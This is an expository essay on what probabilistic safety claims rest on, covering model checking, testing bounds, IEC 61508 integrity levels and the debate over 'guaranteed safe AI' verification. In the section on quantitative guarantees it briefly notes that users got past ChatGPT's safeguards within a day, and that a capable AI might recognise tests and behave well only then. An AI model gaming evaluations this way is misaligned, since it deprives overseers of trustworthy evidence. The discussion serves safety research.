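The survey is good evidence that the method can be applied to many kinds of system, but it cannot show how often attempts succeed, because there is no count of failed attempts. PRISM's creators are among its authors, and it describes its examples as "some of the successful applications". A team that gave up because its model was too large, or because nobody knew the probabilities, would probably not have published a paper.

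Publications are also a poor measure of industrial use. The survey mentions researchers from the engineering company ABB who evaluated the reliability of a control system with more than 100 components. Other companies may use these tools without publishing anything, and a published industrial study may have had no effect on the product. A bibliography centred on PRISM can miss work done only with Storm or Modest. Measuring how often model checking changes a design would require following a set of projects from the start, including those that produce no paper.

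## What a probabilistic safety claim rests on

Safety studies often end in a statement of the form "the probability of harm is at most p". For the plant with two pumps, the statement was that it goes down within 24 hours with probability at most 0.01. A model checker proves this for the model. To apply it to a real plant, an engineer needs five premises:

1. The model's states and probabilities match the world.
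2. The formula captures the harm.
3. Whatever has no known probability appears in the model as a free choice.
4. The policy in the analysis is the one in use.
5. The computed number is right.

### The model and the world

The pump model includes failures and repairs but no power cuts. Suppose a power cut stops both pumps once every 1,000 hours on average. The probability that the plant goes down within 24 hours then rises from 0.0083 to 0.032, and the mean time until it goes down falls from 2,650 hours to about 730. The plant violates the requirement even though every number in the original model was correct, and more data on pump failures would not have revealed that power cuts were missing.

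Defenders of formal guarantees reply that a model can be inexact and still safe to rely on. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by one of them, explains that the model must allow everything that can really happen, but may also allow things that cannot. A monitor can compare the running system with the model and switch to a cautious backup controller when they disagree. This helps if the disagreement shows up before the harm does, but in a power cut the monitor detects nothing wrong until both pumps have stopped.

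Models learned from data have a further weakness, because a safety argument has to establish causal effects and these models may capture only correlations. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a model may correctly associate poor visibility with collisions. That correlation does not establish how the risk changes when visibility gets worse.

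### The formula and the harm

The formula `P<=0.01 [ F<=24 "down" ]` does not cover a plant that keeps running but pumps contaminated water. Harm is even harder to define for a chatbot. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases. Forbidding only advice that the system "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

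But a formula can avoid defining harm in general by forbidding a larger set of states that is easier to describe, such as those where the pressure is above half of what the tank can withstand. This works well when engineers know which physical quantities lead to the harm.

### Unknown probabilities as free choices

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people like the unknown schedulers of earlier sections. The model lists possible behaviours for each person, and the requirement must hold under all of them.

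However, the worst case can be too pessimistic to be useful. If nobody knows how reliably the repair crew turns up, and the model leaves this as a free choice, then in the worst case the crew never comes and the plant's mean time until it goes down is 150 hours. Similarly, if a model lets a pedestrian do anything, the pedestrian can always step in front of a moving car.

Modellers therefore restrict the choices, for example by assuming that the crew starts work within eight hours. The bound becomes useful again, but it now depends on the restriction. Even a little freedom can make a large difference, as with the uncertain die in First Orchard.

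### The deployed policy and the computed number

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson asks how anyone can know that a physical machine matches the one described in a proof, with no backdoors or manufacturing defects. Cryptographic authentication partly answers this, since it can tie a proof to a particular program, but it requires trustworthy hardware and cannot detect a worn sensor. The proof also stops applying when someone retrains the policy.

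Nora Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research funder ARIA. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann treats as an open problem how to give outsiders good reason to trust that a proof concerns the system in question.

The premise about the computed number has the best support. Model checkers have returned wrong values, but a small verified program can now check a certificate for the result. As proofs become more reliable, the remaining doubt is mostly about the specification and the assumptions. Ammann argues that people must examine these most carefully.

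### Three kinds of probability

A safety report can contain three quite different kinds of uncertainty, all of which people express as probabilities:

| Kind | Example from the plant | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance inside the model | The plant goes down within 24 hours with probability 0.0083. | A better design, such as a third pump |
| Confidence in the estimated numbers | With 95% confidence, a pump fails at most 0.01 times per hour. | More data on pumps |
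| Doubt about the model's form | The model may lack a cause of failure, such as power cuts. | A search for missing causes |

A model checker computes the probability of an event within the model. Statistical methods can add a confidence level, as in a PAC guarantee. The result cannot reflect doubt about the model's form, because it is a probability over the model's own runs, and the model being wrong is not an event in those runs. The result is therefore the same however much an engineer trusts the model.

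One could assign weights to several models. With a weight of 0.9 for the model without power cuts and 0.1 for the one with them, the plant goes down within 24 hours with probability 0.0107, just above the limit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recommends a similar method, in which a system keeps a probability distribution over competing theories to avoid overconfident predictions. But the model checker does not supply the weights, and all of the models may omit floods.

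Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that accounts for doubt about the model. Suppose a proof shows that a policy is safe for $n$ steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step. We should expect the policy to be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For 1,000 steps and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, this bound is about 0.999. To support a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over 1,000 steps, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about $10^{-12}$. It is hard to see what evidence could justify that much confidence in a model of a complicated environment.

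### What failure-free tests can show

Testing the real system avoids the question of whether a model is right. Suppose a system passes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its failure probability is $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability drops to 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

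A bound of 10⁻⁹ therefore needs about three billion trials, which would take 95 years at one per second. A single failure would raise the bound to about $4.7/n$.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The test supports this conclusion only weakly, because a car with exactly that rate would complete the test without a failure 37% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the rate is three failures per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that the result may stop being valid if other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars.

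A model can give much smaller failure probabilities by combining the failure rates of components. Suppose a car misses an obstacle only if its camera, radar and laser scanner all fail, each with probability at most 1/1,000. If the failures are independent, the probability of a miss is at most 10⁻⁹. About 4,100 failure-free trials per sensor, or 12,300 in total, are enough to establish all three component bounds with 95% confidence.

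The independence assumption takes the place of nearly three billion trials. Suppose that in one trial out of 100,000, dense fog blinds all three sensors. The overall probability that the car fails to detect the obstacle is then at least 10⁻⁵, or 10,000 times the calculated bound. A series of 4,100 trials has a 96% chance of including no such fog, so the component tests would probably not reveal the problem.

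A modeller who thinks of fog can add it as a state and estimate its frequency from weather records. Ruling out every other common cause requires an argument about the design, for example that the sensors use different physical principles and have separate power supplies. Ruling them out from test data alone would take billions of trials of the whole system.

### Safety integrity levels

Industrial standards also use very small failure probabilities, but combine them with other requirements. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as stopping a blade when someone opens its cover. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). A risk assessment based on the probability and severity of harm determines the required level.

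IEC sets separate targets for functions that are rarely needed and those that operate frequently or continuously. For rarely needed functions, the target is the probability that the function fails when needed. Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ Frequently Asked Questions* lists the ranges, although its heading wrongly describes them as probabilities per hour. The last column applies the $3/n$ rule to the upper end of each range:

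| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |

"Rarely" means at most once a year, so demonstrating SIL 4 through normal operation of a single plant would take at least 30,000 years. Engineers therefore calculate the probability of failure from component data. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe probabilistic model checking as one way to do this. The airbag study compared designs with such standards.

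In a worked example from the manufacturer ABB, a loss of cooling water could rupture a distillation column and cause a fire. Multiplying the frequency of the initial fault by the failure probabilities of the existing protections gives 10⁻⁷ fires a year. Adding a safety function that fails once in 100 demands reduces this to 10⁻⁹. This rate, one fire in a billion years, is calculated rather than observed, and it depends on the protections failing independently. They may not if, for example, the alarm and the control system share a power supply.

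IEC (2022) states that safety integrity covers systematic failures, such as software faults, as well as random hardware failures. A software fault is present in every copy of the program, so installing a second copy doesn't protect against it. To qualify, a product must therefore meet the standard's requirements for quality control, minimum levels of redundancy and independent assessment, as well as its numerical target. Higher safety integrity levels require more rigorous engineering.

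### Quantitative guarantees for advanced AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers of advanced AI systems should have to provide quantitative guarantees as well. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its environment, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves a bound on the probability of violating the specification. These could be an MDP, a PCTL formula and a model checker, but the proposal also allows richer world models, including distributions over models.

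Their main reason is that testing cannot rule out rare or hidden failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A more capable system might recognise a test and behave well only then. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later helped reduce the collapse rate to below 0.4% per decade.

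The bridge example supports using theory, but not necessarily proofs. Dickson points out that engineers treat such calculations as estimates, and that no engineered system in the physical world has the proposed kind of guarantee. Formal verification of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars showed only that certain bugs were absent. It did not cover the landing itself, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

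### Is an adequate world model possible?

Critics mainly object that nobody can build an adequate model of an open environment. Dickson gives the example of predicting whether a new DNA sequence is dangerous. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather examine the threats directly. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich objects that proving safety in an open world would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty.

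Defenders answer that a guarantee does not need a complete simulation. To show that a virus cannot infect people, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This makes the modelling task much smaller. The check would reject some useful gene therapies, but that is acceptable for the sake of caution. However, Dickson had already mentioned that a sequence could also cause harm if inserted directly into a cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The check is safe only if the list of routes to harm is complete, so doubt about the model's form remains.

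Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is less convincing than it sounds, because an attacker needs accurate predictions only for its chosen plan, while a safety guarantee has to cover every way harm could occur. Their stronger reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least lets other people examine them.

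The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson expects it to help more with proofs than with modelling, and fears that AI good enough to build the models would arrive too late. Defenders expect narrower AI assistants to help experts write models that people can still check.

The disagreement has narrowed somewhat. In the essay, the defender accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots or problems dominated by chaotic dynamics, and recommends it for areas with well-understood science, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Recent work on learned world models supports the critics' concern about the gap between model and reality. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) states that this gap can never close completely, and *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not establish safety.

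In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose an AI system that only predicts and is never rewarded for the effects of its predictions. Their theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group with similar training error. The second is the factor by which training can increase this share. They argue that both numbers are small, and the safety claim depends on those arguments. The bound also measures danger by the best predictions that the available data and prior assumptions support. They write that their theorems do not settle whether those predictions capture the relevant hazards.

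ARIA's programme originally aimed to build international agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper", but Ammann now considers timely agreement less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the £59 million programme has dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and will concentrate first on cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple attributes the earlier decision to stop funding specialised AI to the unexpectedly fast progress of general models.

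None of these reasons is a failure to model physical systems, so the change does not show that the critics were right. The programme still plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, but for now it is working mainly on software. A formal model can match software far more closely than it can match a physical system, and both Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds consider formal verification useful for software.
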